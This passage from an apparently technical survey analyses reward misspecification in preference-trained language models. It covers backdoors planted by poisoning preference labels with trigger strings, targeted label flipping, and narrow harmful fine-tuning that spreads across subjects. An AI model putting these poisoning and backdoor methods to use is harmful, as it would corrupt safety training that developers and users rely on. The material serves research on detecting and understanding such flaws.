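One remedy is to divide each sum by the number of tokens in the response. In the example, this gives 0.5 for the refusal and 0.05 for the harmful answer, so the gap becomes +0.45. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a version of DPO that uses this average in the training loss, because with sums the gap "partly reflects length rather than quality".

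Whether the average is the right quantity depends on how the model was trained. It is right for the model in *Limite 1B*, because that model's loss was written in terms of the average. For a model trained with ordinary DPO or reinforcement learning, the derivation yields the sum. The sum is larger for the harmful answer in the example, which became about 1,800 times more likely, than for the refusal, which became about 150 times more likely. Chen and colleagues add that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so a ranking based on them may not correspond to anything the model does. Xie and colleagues use the sum.

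### The backdoor test

Testing whether a negative gap identifies real flaws requires a model with a known flaw. Xie and colleagues took theirs from a competition that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. The organisers had trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to be harmless and planted a backdoor in each. A backdoor is a secret string, or trigger, that makes a model misbehave when the string appears in the prompt.

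The organisers planted the backdoors by poisoning 25% of the preference data, a high rate chosen to make the backdoors strong. The data came from a public dataset of 42,000 training examples, each with a question, two responses and a label for the safer response. In this kind of attack, a malicious labeller adds the trigger to a harmful request and marks the harmful response as preferred. Reinforcement learning on the poisoned preferences then produces a model that refuses ordinary harmful requests but complies when the trigger is present. Each of the five models had its own trigger, such as "ILoveAppleJuice".

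The backdoor is a good test case because the labels favoured harm on triggered prompts. If the reward gap works as a measure, it should be negative on those prompts and mostly positive on others.

Xie and colleagues circulated their test in 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. For each prompt, they sampled one response from the poisoned model without any trigger, which they treated as harmless, and another with the model's own trigger, which they treated as harmful. For example, when asked for a list of bad insults, one model replied "Please don't do that" without the trigger and said it had lots of them when the trigger was added.

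They kept this pair of responses fixed and calculated the gap on three versions of the prompt: with nothing added, with the triggers of the other four models, and with the model's own trigger. The reference model was the original Llama-2-7B. The misspecification rate was about 20% with nothing added, around 40% with the other models' triggers, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger.

The design's best feature is that it uses the same two responses with all three versions of the prompt. The responses differ in wording and length, but a fixed preference for longer answers can't explain why the rate rose from 20% to 99%, since only the prompt changed.

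### How much of the result is built in

A bigger problem is how Xie and colleagues chose the responses. They sampled the harmful response from the triggered model and then scored it under the same trigger. A model gives a high probability to text it has just produced, so the harmful response started with an advantage.

This advantage can be stated exactly. When responses are drawn from the aligned model on some prompt, their implicit reward on that prompt, averaged over many draws, is the KL divergence between the aligned model and the reference, which can't be negative. This holds regardless of the responses' content. On the triggered prompt, the guarantee applies to the harmful response but not to the harmless one, which was drawn from a different prompt. Without the trigger, the harmless response has the advantage instead.

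Once the triggers in the backdoor test worked, a rate close to 100% was nearly guaranteed, unless the original Llama-2-7B responded to them in the same way. The same would happen with a model trained to answer in French whenever a prompt ends with a certain word. If we sampled an English answer without the word and a French answer with it, then scored both with the word present, the French answer would win almost every time. That measurement would be correct, because training did reward French there, but anyone could have learned this by reading the two samples. The experimenters also had to know each trigger before they could sample the harmful response, so the test provides little evidence about whether the gap can find a flaw that nobody has planted.

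The definition of misspecification requires human judgement, but the test labelled responses by whether they were sampled with the trigger. If a poisoned model happened to give a bad answer without its trigger, or a mild one with it, the sign of the reward gap would mean little for that prompt.

Rando and colleagues' competition provides a partial check. They trained an explicit reward model on an unpoisoned version of the same dataset and used it to score each backdoored model's answers, with safer answers scoring higher. The table lists these scores, averaged over the five models, beside the misspecification rates.

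| String added to the prompt | Misspecification rate, Xie and colleagues | Average safety score, Rando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 20% | +2.5 |
| A string other than the model's trigger | around 40% | +0.8 |
| The model's own trigger | nearly 99% | −7.3 |

For the middle row, Xie and colleagues used the other models' triggers, while Rando and colleagues used random strings. But both measures rank the conditions in the same order, and the explicit model doesn't use the poisoned models' log-ratios. Its scores confirm that the triggers made the responses much worse and that unrelated strings also did some damage. They can't confirm that the gap detects anything beyond this change in behaviour.

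The two papers also seem to differ on which model unrelated strings disturb most. Xie and colleagues single out the third, with rates above 50% for some strings. In Rando and colleagues' results, the first model's score fell most, from 2.78 to −0.50, while the third's fell from 2.00 to 0.59. If both papers number the models the same way, either the choice of strings matters a lot or the reward gap and the safety score respond to different things.

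The most interesting result may be that, with nothing added, the gap was negative for about 20% of prompts, even though the harmless response had the built-in advantage. Xie and colleagues take this rate as a sign that the models are reasonably aligned, which is fair as a comparison with 99%. But their reading doesn't explain why a model that refuses should so often have a negative gap.

Very small probabilities could be part of the explanation. Suppose the stock refusal rose from $e^{-20}$ under Llama-2-7B to $e^{-2}$ in the poisoned model, and the harmful reply rose from $e^{-60}$ to $e^{-40}$. The gains are 18 and 20, so the gap is −2, but the poisoned model would still produce that harmful reply only about four times in a billion billion attempts. Poisoned training could have this effect because it teaches the model a style of harmful reply that the original model would hardly ever write,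 and some of that training may carry over to prompts without the trigger. Some harmful replies are also longer, which may contribute.

A less circular test would use the competition's dataset, which already contains pairs of responses with the safer one labelled, none of them generated by the poisoned models. One could score each pair with and without the trigger and measure how often the sign of the reward gap changes. A high rate would be much stronger evidence, because neither response would have been selected for being likely under the trigger.

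### Ordinary aligned models

Xie and colleagues also measured the gap in models without planted backdoors, including two sizes of Vicuna (a chat model built on Llama), Llama2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b-instruct. The prompts came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful target response. They used a fifth of these for testing. On the unaltered instructions, the gaps were mostly above zero in all the models.

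On plainly harmful requests, these models' implicit rewards mostly ranked the harmless response first. This is reassuring, but the test design favours that result. The harmless response was again sampled from the aligned model on the same prompt used for scoring, while the harmful one came from the dataset. The sampling advantage that inflated the 99% in the backdoor test therefore makes the models look better here.

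The paper mainly uses the gap for automated red teaming, in which a system generates prompts intended to make aligned models misbehave. On these prompts, the gaps fell to around zero, and nearly half were negative in most of the models. Llama2-7b-chat was the exception, with positive gaps throughout. It still failed to refuse 4.8% of the test instructions on the first attempt and 10.6% within ten attempts, according to a keyword check. The check counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, so some of those replies may have been harmless. If the others were harmful, Llama2-7b-chat is a real example of the case in the bottom row of the first table, because training had moved the odds towards refusal on every prompt but not always far enough.

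For Vicuna-13b, the gap separated successful attack prompts from unsuccessful ones with an AUROC of 0.97. This means that a randomly chosen successful prompt had a lower gap than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The log-probability of the harmful target response had an AUROC of 0.82. These results support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the gap is the better indicator of a successful attack.

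It is less clear that the reward interpretation explains why the gap predicts well. The gap includes the aligned model's probability of the harmless response, which the rival measure omits. A prompt that makes a refusal unlikely will tend to produce something other than a refusal, whatever training rewarded. The natural comparison would be the aligned model's log-odds without the reference model. If that also scored 0.97, the gap would predict well only because half of it describes current behaviour.

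### The choice of reference model

Llama-2-7B was a defensible reference for the backdoored models because they all started from it, though the gap then reflects all of their training, not just the poisoned preferences. In the later experiments, Xie and colleagues used the same reference for every target. Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat descend from Llama-2-7B, but Vicuna-13b descends from Llama-2-13B, and Mistral-7b-instruct comes from a base model that a different company trained from scratch.

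For Mistral, the gap therefore includes every difference between two companies' pretraining. Suppose that on some prompt the log-odds of refusing over complying are −1 for Mistral's base model, −2 for the aligned Mistral and −3 for Llama-2-7B. Training made compliance more likely, so the aligned model's gap against its own base is −1. But its gap against Llama-2-7B is +1, which makes the reward appear correct.

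Xie and colleagues argue that the choice of reference model can be "greatly relaxed". When they replaced Llama-2-7B with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, their system still broke Llama2-7b-chat within ten attempts on 10.6% of test instructions, the same rate as with Llama-2-7B, although its first-attempt rate fell from 4.8% to zero. With no reference, both rates were zero. They attribute this to the reference's regularising effect, since without it the search focuses too heavily on making the harmless response unlikely. These results measure how well the gap guides a search, which even a poor estimate of the reward can do, so they don't establish that TinyLlama gives the right sign for any particular prompt.

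The choice of reference model matters even within one model family. Yuan and colleagues calculated the reference margin on a general preference dataset under three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and a preference-trained model. Margins shifted further towards the preferred responses as the reference received more training, but even the preference-trained model favoured the worse response in about 45% of pairs. Since the gap subtracts this margin, measuring the same aligned model against a reference with more training gives smaller gaps on average, and some may change sign.

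*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea to Gemma and Llama models, neither of which was trained from the other, by treating the difference between them as a reward. It works out the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, and uses it to study which words for agency and communion (roughly, personal achievement and social connection) each family favours. This reward describes how the two models differ, and no one used it in training.

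The same paper reports that raw log-ratios give very large scores to junk tokens that neither model would output. It therefore multiplies each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. A token that goes from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ has a log-ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is only about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. A token that goes from 0.2 to 0.3 has a log-ratio of 0.4 and a weighted score of 0.1. This works for single tokens but would be of little use for whole responses, because nearly all of them have such small probabilities that their scores would be close to zero.

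Sometimes the reference is missing. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, notes that the developers of some DPO models don't clearly document which reference they used. The reference can be left out, but ten DPO models ranked responses clearly less accurately without theirs. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual fallback, which is to set the reference probability to 1 for every response. The gap then reduces to the aligned model's log-odds. In the first table, the weakened cautious model would go from −0.98 to +1.10, and the very compliant one from +4.1 to −2.08. Both signs flip because the calculation now measures the aligned model's behaviour instead of its change from the reference.

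Whoever trains the model can keep an exact reference. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on top of a frozen base model, so switching the adapter off restores the reference exactly. For a finished model from someone else's multi-stage pipeline, the best available reference is usually whichever earlier checkpoint the developer has released.

### Newer models and closed ones

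There appears to be no published replication of the backdoor test, or of the gap measurements on harmful prompts, for the open-weight pairs of base and aligned models released in 2025 and 2026, although anyone who can run both models can calculate the gap. The evidence on harmful prompts still comes mainly from one paper and from models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that are two or more generations old.

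The nearest recent work is *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tested 24 reward models. The implicit reward of one, a DPO version of Llama 3.1 8B, picked the intended response in about 55% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An explicit reward model from the same family, Tulu 3, picked it in about 63%. This adds to Lin and colleagues' evidence that implicit rewards generalise worse than explicit ones. The DPO model also scored 55% on the part of the benchmark labelled "Safety", but the prompts there only look dangerous, Zhou and Li filtered out refusals, and the task was to match a response's style to the user's stated wishes. The result therefore doesn't show whether a modern model's implicit reward ranks a refusal above instructions for forgery.

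Outsiders can't measure the gap for closed models. They would need the aligned model's probability for any response they choose, including harmful ones it would hardly ever write. Commercial interfaces typically return only the generated text, or at most the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. If the model refuses, the opening words of the harmful answer are unlikely to be among them. Outsiders would also need the reference model, and companies that keep their aligned models closed rarely release the checkpoints they trained them from.

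An outsider can get round part of the problem by sending the same request thousands of times to estimate how often the model refuses and how often it complies. This approximates the first half of the gap for broad classes of response. The second half depends on a model that the outsider can't query. Substituting an open model would raise the same difficulty as using Llama-2-7B for Mistral, with no way to check the size of the error. Xie and colleagues therefore report no reward gaps for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They tested whether prompts generated against an open model also worked on these closed models, and many did, but such tests measure the models' behaviour and not their implicit rewards.

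## Errors in the learned reward from labels, coverage and the base model

A negative reward gap shows that training favoured the harmful response, but not why. To find the cause, researchers vary one part of training, such as the labels or the starting model, and see how the ranking of responses changes. They mostly do this with explicit reward models, which need no reference model.

### Noisy and poisoned labels

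Human raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies often found agreement below 77% on three standard tasks, one of which is picking the less harmful reply in a dialogue. If all pairs were equally hard, 77% agreement would mean that each rater sides with the majority about 87% of the time, since two raters then agree with probability 0.87² + 0.13². Even a perfect reward would then match only about 87% of the labels. The large reward model that *InfAlign* uses as a stand-in for the truth matches 77.0% of the harmlessness labels, so its mismatches probably include many rater errors as well as its own.

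Individual raters are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets that include safety questions, PRISM and PluriHarms, and looks for similar prompts where the same rater's scores differ by 15 points or more. It finds that such differences are "a routine feature of how the typical annotator treats similar prompts". Some of them may be sensible, because the paper used an automatic measure of meaning to find similar prompts. That measure could easily match "How do I spot a fake ID?" with "How do I make a fake ID?", and a careful rater would score the same kind of answer to them very differently.

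Random noise does less damage than one might expect. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer the refusal, and coin flips replace a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels. The refusal then wins with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

Random label noise shrinks the refusal's reward advantage but never reverses it. If labelers prefer the refusal with probability $p = 0.9$, the Bradley-Terry reward difference is 2.2. If coin flips replace a quarter of the labels, the probability $p'$ falls to 0.8 and the difference falls to 1.4.

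*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on clean labels scored 0.843 on average on RewardBench. With 25% random corruption it scored 0.804, and it fell to 0.532, close to chance, only when all the labels were random. On the Safety part, it scored 0.897 without noise and between 0.743 and 0.895 in every noisy condition short of fully random labels. The paper takes this as a sign that safety preferences have a clearer signal. That seems right, but at 0.743 the model still gets about a quarter of the safety comparisons wrong, compared with about a tenth at 0.897.

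The algebra also assumes plenty of labels and uniform noise, and neither assumption holds for unusual harmful requests. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), noise is pervasive in public preference datasets regardless of who supplied the labels, and it is heavier on complex or ambiguous prompts. If a pair has only one label and $p'$ is 0.8, that label has a 20% chance of being wrong. The reward model can correct such errors only by pooling evidence from similar prompts, and an unusual request has few similar prompts.

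Someone who chooses which labels to flip can do much more harm by flipping fewer. In a dataset of 100,000 preference pairs, for example, 2,000 might concern harmful requests. Flipping 1,500 of those changes only 1.5% of the dataset, but it lowers the preference for refusing among them from 90% to 30%, and the reward difference falls from +2.2 to −0.85.

*SAFER* (2025) tested this kind of targeted flipping. It finds safety-related features inside a reward model and uses them to choose which labels to corrupt or clean. Even with a simpler comparison method, called "reward-based", safety accuracy in one of the two reward models tested fell from 89.9% with 0.5% of labels flipped to 77.7% with 5% flipped. A developer would notice this attack, because accuracy on ordinary chat fell even further, from 88.8% to 57.5%. Still, flipping 5% of the labels did more damage than randomly corrupting 25% did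 in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, although the two experiments used different models and data.

Label noise and poisoning both produce wrong training signals. When poisoned labels favour harm, a model that ranks the harmful response first has learned the preference in its labels. The labels for the backdoored models favoured harm in this way, and those models had misspecification rates near 99%.

### Labels that record something other than safety

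Labels can also differ from the intended reward when raters follow their instructions correctly. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they ranked responses for InstructGPT. The most helpful answer to a request for a fake ID is a list of materials and steps, so a rater following those instructions would rank it first.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of each response in two public datasets widely used for safety training. In PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs), it classified 82.2% of the "chosen" responses as unsafe. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs), it classified 87.2% of the "rejected" responses as safe.

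The problem is less serious than these percentages suggest. As Kumar and colleagues explain, "chosen" in PKU-SafeRLHF means only the safer of the two responses. If one response gives full forging instructions and the other gives vague ones, the vague one is chosen, and the ranking is correct even though both are unsafe. Kumar and colleagues call such labels "effectively inverted", which is too strong for a method like DPO that learns from the comparison. However, the pair doesn't show whether a refusal is better than both responses, and a developer who fine-tunes on the chosen responses alone will teach the model to give vague forging instructions.

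For HH-RLHF, Kumar and colleagues say that "rejected" reflects lower helpfulness. These labels harm safety only when a safe response loses to an unsafe one, not when it loses to a better safe one. The 87.2% figure doesn't separate these cases, but it does show that "rejected" is a poor label for "unsafe" in this dataset. They dealt with both problems by keeping only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

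### Subtracting a penalty for unsafe responses

If labels record helpfulness, one remedy is to collect a second label for safety and combine the two. In May 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, described a way to do this without training a separate reward model. Each response has a flag $s$, which is 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the reward becomes

$$r_{\mathrm{safe}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - C\,s(x,y),$$

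where $r$ is the helpfulness reward and $C$ is a positive constant.

Suppose 80% of raters find the forging instructions more helpful than the refusal. The instructions lead in helpfulness by $\log 4$, or about 1.4. With $C = 1$ they still lead by 0.4, so the combined reward is misspecified. With $C = 2$ the refusal leads by 0.6. Any $C$ above 1.4 corrects the order for this pair. A single $C$ corrects every mixed pair if it exceeds the largest helpfulness lead of any unsafe response.

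A bigger $C$ also makes the trained model refuse more reliably. The usual formula for the optimal model applies with $r_{\mathrm{safe}}$ in place of $r$, so the optimal model's odds of refusing rather than complying are $e^{(C-1.4)/\beta}$ times the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $C = 2$, that factor is above 400. As $C$ goes to infinity, the probability of every unsafe response goes to zero, and under mild assumptions the solution matches that of a stricter problem that forbids unsafe responses. But the penalty never changes the order of two unsafe responses, because it cancels when both are flagged as unsafe. The more helpful set of forging instructions still gets the higher reward.

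Nguyen and colleagues turn this reward into a training loss by working out what the ratio of the two responses' probabilities should be, and penalising the model for missing it. Different ways of measuring the miss give different losses. One choice gives an existing method called SafeDPO, whose loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + C(s_w - s_l)\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the implicit reward of the more helpful response minus that of the other, without the factor $\beta$, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are their flags. If the more helpful response is also the safe one, the bracket is $\beta\Delta - C$, and the loss stays high until $\beta\Delta$ exceeds $C$. The penalty therefore sets a target for the reward gap, whereas in ordinary DPO a pair starts to have less influence on training once the gap is modestly positive.

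When the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe, the bracket becomes $\beta\Delta + C$. The loss still falls as $\Delta$ rises, so each update moves the model towards the unsafe response. A large $C$ makes the update tiny but doesn't reverse it. In theory, labels from enough raters would correct this, because some raters will prefer the refusal and their labels produce much larger updates in the other direction, but many datasets have only one label per pair.

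Nguyen and colleagues handle this by swapping the labels on any pair in which the unsafe response won and dropping any pair in which both responses are unsafe. They present these steps as a way to get the effect of a huge $C$ without the numerical problems it causes, since $C$ enters the loss as $e^{C}$. But with one label per pair, it is the swap that reverses the preference, and the penalty then adds emphasis.

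That emphasis can be extreme. In the loss that Nguyen and colleagues prefer, with their best setting of $C = 30$, the formula gives a pair with one safe and one unsafe response a weight of about $10^{15}$ at the start of training, compared with 0.5 for a pair whose responses have the same safety flag. Their training settings cap the size of each update, which keeps training stable, but the mixed pairs probably still determine most of the update in any batch that contains them.

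The experiments used two small models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, and about 27,000 training pairs from a version of PKU-SafeRLHF that has both kinds of label. Separate reward and cost models scored the answers to roughly 3,000 test prompts. Nguyen and colleagues report that, on both models, BSO produced answers that were more helpful and more often harmless than those from four alternatives, including SafeDPO. Using DeepSeek-V4 as a second judge gave the same result for the Llama model. They present these results only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

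They also varied $C$ from 5 to 50 on the smaller model. Low values left the model helpful but barely improved its safety, 30 gave the best balance, and harmlessness got worse again at 40 and above. This decline doesn't follow from the formula for $r_{\mathrm{safe}}$, under which a larger penalty should only make the optimal model safer. The likely cause is the difficulty of optimising with weights that grow exponentially in $C$.

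BSO addresses an incorrect training signal. Its tests include safety prompts, but these come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the tests don't show whether the corrected ranking holds for other kinds of requests.

### Prompts unlike the training data

A reward model can learn from perfect labels and still fail on prompts that the labels never covered. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with responses, which reinforcement learning changes so that the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training pairs. It suggests continuing to collect labels as the language model changes and including adversarial prompts.

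Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence on how much coverage matters, because they held the labels fixed. They started with three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusal training had already been removed, and trained each with DPO on the same cleaned pairs. One condition used a random order, and another put the easy pairs first. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer before DPO resembled the safe response more than the unsafe one. Training ran in three stages, with the model from each stage serving as the reference model for the next.

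The staged version gave harmful answers less often than ordinary DPO on three benchmarks not used in training, by 13.6 percentage points on average. Across five kinds of jailbreak attack, the success rate was 16.5 points lower. Both versions learned from the same labels, so labelling errors can't explain the difference. At least that much of the failure on new prompts came from the way ordinary DPO generalised. However, Kumar and colleagues measured only behaviour on the new prompts and didn't calculate reward gaps.

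Explicit reward models do well on current safety benchmarks. RewardBench 2 counts a success only if the best of four responses gets the highest score, so guessing would give 25%. On its Safety part, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports 96.3% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 94.0% for the version built on Qwen3-8B. Both are open models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. If each of the three worse responses had an equal and independent chance of beating the best one, a score of 96.3% would mean about one wrong ranking in every 80 pairwise comparisons.

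This benchmark score is much higher than the 77% agreement with harmlessness labels mentioned earlier, although clear-cut benchmark answers are easier to match than noisy human labels. Explicit reward models also generalise better than implicit rewards. But a benchmark contains only prompts that its designers thought of, and an attacker can keep searching until they find one of the remaining failures.

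### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Brian Christian and colleagues, January 2026) measured this dependence in ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and the others on Meta's Llama 3 family.

One simple method is to have reward models score one-word answers to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This requires no sampling, and every model scores the same options. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

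To test whether this was more than an anecdote, Christian and colleagues took lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "capability") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did and communion words lower. The two groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized effect.

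Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as the best thing but lower as the worst thing. This reversal shows that they were ranking the words as answers to the question, because a general preference for agency words would have raised their rank in both cases. The same check gave weaker results for a second word list, based on moral categories. The ranking reversed for words about care but not for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, which the same group of models ranked higher as both the best and the worst thing. That looks more like a general preference for certain words than a difference in values.

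The differences extend to the top-scoring answers, which reinforcement learning would push a chat model towards. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both groups therefore favoured communion in their top ten, and Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to Gemma-based ones.

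#### Tracing the difference back

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the language models that the reward models were built on. They compared the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained ones, which had not yet had any preference training.

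They also treated the difference between the two models as an implicit reward, using the weighted log-ratio described earlier so that improbable junk tokens don't dominate the scores. Each token's score is

$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama.

With this weighting, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50. A word would get that score if its probability were 1% under Gemma and 29% under Llama. "Love" had the lowest score, apart from a formatting symbol. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 combinations of Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them, and the difference mostly grew with model size.

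To test the weighted score against a known answer, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer the "best thing" questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then compared the altered model with the original on nine questions left out of training, and checked whether each of eight candidate scores put the ten words in the top ten. Four of the scores, including the weighted one, recovered all ten words when the test prompts had the same chat formatting as the training prompts. Without matching formatting, the weighted score tied for best with a variant that weights by the altered model's probability alone. They chose the weighted score because swapping the two models only flips its sign.

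The raw log-ratio wasn't among the four that passed, which is a reason for caution when applying it to single tokens. But the test was easy, because the altered model answered every question with an implanted word and reading its answers would have revealed the change. A subtle preference that rarely showed up in the output would, by design, get a weighted score near zero.

#### How much preference data it takes to remove

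Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings so that only the starting model would differ. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the two reward models started far apart on agency and communion and moved closer together early in training. They stopped converging about a third of the way through, and a gap remained.

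Christian and colleagues also trained on different amounts of a second dataset, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data shrank the gap between Gemma and Llama, and roughly 100,000 pairs mostly removed it. The choice of dataset made little difference. But a third model, Qwen 2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from Llama at the largest amount of data. On the 77,000-pair dataset, that difference didn't narrow at all during training. They also found a striking gap in another group's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's training method deliberately preserves part of the original language model.

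The labels were identical, so they can't have caused the difference between the trained models. The difference comes from how the models generalise. The preference pairs don't determine the results of many comparisons, which depend instead on the starting model. This isn't strictly misspecification, because no developer has said whether "Freedom" or "Love" is the better answer.

None of the experiments used harmful prompts, and Christian and colleagues say that preference training deals effectively with harmful content. Developers label a lot of data on obviously harmful requests, so the base model has less influence on the learned reward for them. The finding is more worrying for requests with few or conflicting labels, such as the novelist's question about forgers. Two reward models trained on the same labels might rank the same pair of responses to such a request differently, only because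 they started from different base models.

### Narrow training that spreads

A small amount of bad data can affect rankings far outside its own subject. Researchers first saw this in language models. Models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. In October 2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, by Dhruv Puri and Nikhil Prakash, examined whether something similar happens in reward models.

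Puri and Prakash used the two Skywork models with the high RewardBench 2 scores. Each training pair contained an ordinary request for advice, a sound answer, and an answer that sounded competent but would harm anyone who followed it. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, and the harmful answer says there is usually no need to rush to hospital. They marked the harmful answer as preferred in 1,000 pairs, either all medical or all financial, and trained the models on those pairs. They kept the harmful and sound answers similar in length so that the reward model couldn't learn to prefer answers by length alone.

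A different language model wrote 799 new test pairs covering eight subjects. The table gives the share of these pairs in which each system favoured the harmful answer. It includes chat models from the same two families, which Puri and Prakash either trained with DPO on the same 1,000 pairs or fine-tuned on the harmful answers alone.

| System | Before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
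|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama chat model, DPO | 24.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama chat model, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen reward model | 0% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen chat model, DPO | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Qwen chat model, fine-tuned | 22.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |

(For the Llama reward model after financial training, the paper also gives 95.5% in two places, but its figures for the eight subjects average 97.6%.)

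When trained only on medical advice, the Llama reward model favoured the harmful answer in 86.0% of pairs on the seven other subjects, and when trained only on financial advice, it did so in 97.3%. The medical training carried over least to relationship advice, where the figure was 55%. On open-ended questions, such as what the user should do when bored, the figures were lower, at 16.9% after medical training and 36.9% after financial training.

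#### The comparison with DPO

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than the language models they come from. The rows of the table that seems to support this conclusion measure different things. For the chat models, Puri and Prakash compared the average log-probability per token of the two answers, which shows which answer is more likely under the model, not the implicit reward that DPO trains.

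Ranking answers by likelihood instead of implicit reward could change the result. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens, and before DPO the sound answer leads by 0.10 in log-probability per token. DPO cuts that lead to 0.04. The table counts this pair as sound because the sound answer is still more likely. But the harmful answer has gained 0.06 per token relative to the sound one, or 12 in total, so the implicit reward ranks the harmful answer first. DPO's implicit reward may therefore have reversed on many more pairs than the table suggests. Puri and Prakash had an exact reference model and could have calculated how many.

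Their comparison is still informative about behaviour. The DPO models produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts on the open-ended questions, while the fine-tuned ones gave them in 1.2% to 8% of cases. This is another case where the ranking of prepared answers does not match the model's own output.

#### How the ranking reverses

A reward model computes its score from a single vector, the network's representation at the last token of the response. The score is large if this vector nearly aligns with a fixed readout vector, zero if the two are at right angles, and negative at wider angles. In the original Llama reward model, sound and harmful answers were well separated, at 77.9° and 92.8° to the readout vector on average.

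Training on harmful preferences reduced the angular separation between sound and harmful answers and then reversed it, leaving harmful answers 1.05° to 1.42° closer to the readout vector. Because the vectors are long, even a 1.05° difference changes the reward by about 2.6 points. After ten of the 63 training steps, about 70% of the original separation was gone, but the model still preferred the sound answer in more than 90% of pairs.

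To find out which part of this was due to harmful content, Puri and Prakash trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as preferred. Its separation shrank just as much, to 1.19°, but its average reward still favoured sound answers, by 3 instead of 37. Any narrow training may therefore leave a reward model with smaller margins that are easier to reverse, though Puri and Prakash haven't shown that the shrinking is necessary for the reversal.

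In the harmful fine-tunes, someone labelled incorrect medical answers as better, and the reward model generalised this preference to legal and financial advice. Whether that generalisation is "bad" is debatable, since a general preference for harmful advice fits the training data.

The models did not come to prefer every kind of harm, however. On the Safety part of RewardBench 2, the benchmark closest to harmful prompts in the usual sense, they got worse but still mostly ranked responses correctly. The Llama model fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and to 89.8% after financial training, and the Qwen model fell from 94.0% to about 82% in both cases. A developer who relied on this benchmark would see a reward model that still scored above 80%, and would have no hint that it prefers bad medical advice to good in nearly every case.

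Puri and Prakash ran most configurations only once, both reward models come from the same developer, and they didn't train a chat model against a corrupted reward to see whether it would become harmful too. The control model's training pairs contained no harmful advice, but it still preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, or 19.4% when Puri and Prakash trained all the model's weights instead of a small adapter. The polite answers in its training data were 29% longer than the others and contained 37% more hedging words, and the harmful answers in the test set hedged more than the sound ones. The control model's scores also followed the amount of hedging more closely than the original model's did. It may have learned to reward cautious phrasing, even in answers that gave dangerous advice.

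## Why implicit rewards depend on wording

An implicit reward can rank a refusal above a harmful answer but rank a reworded version of the same refusal below it. This happens because the reward is a sum of per-token log-ratios, and training can raise the probability of some tokens without raising that of others that mean the same thing.

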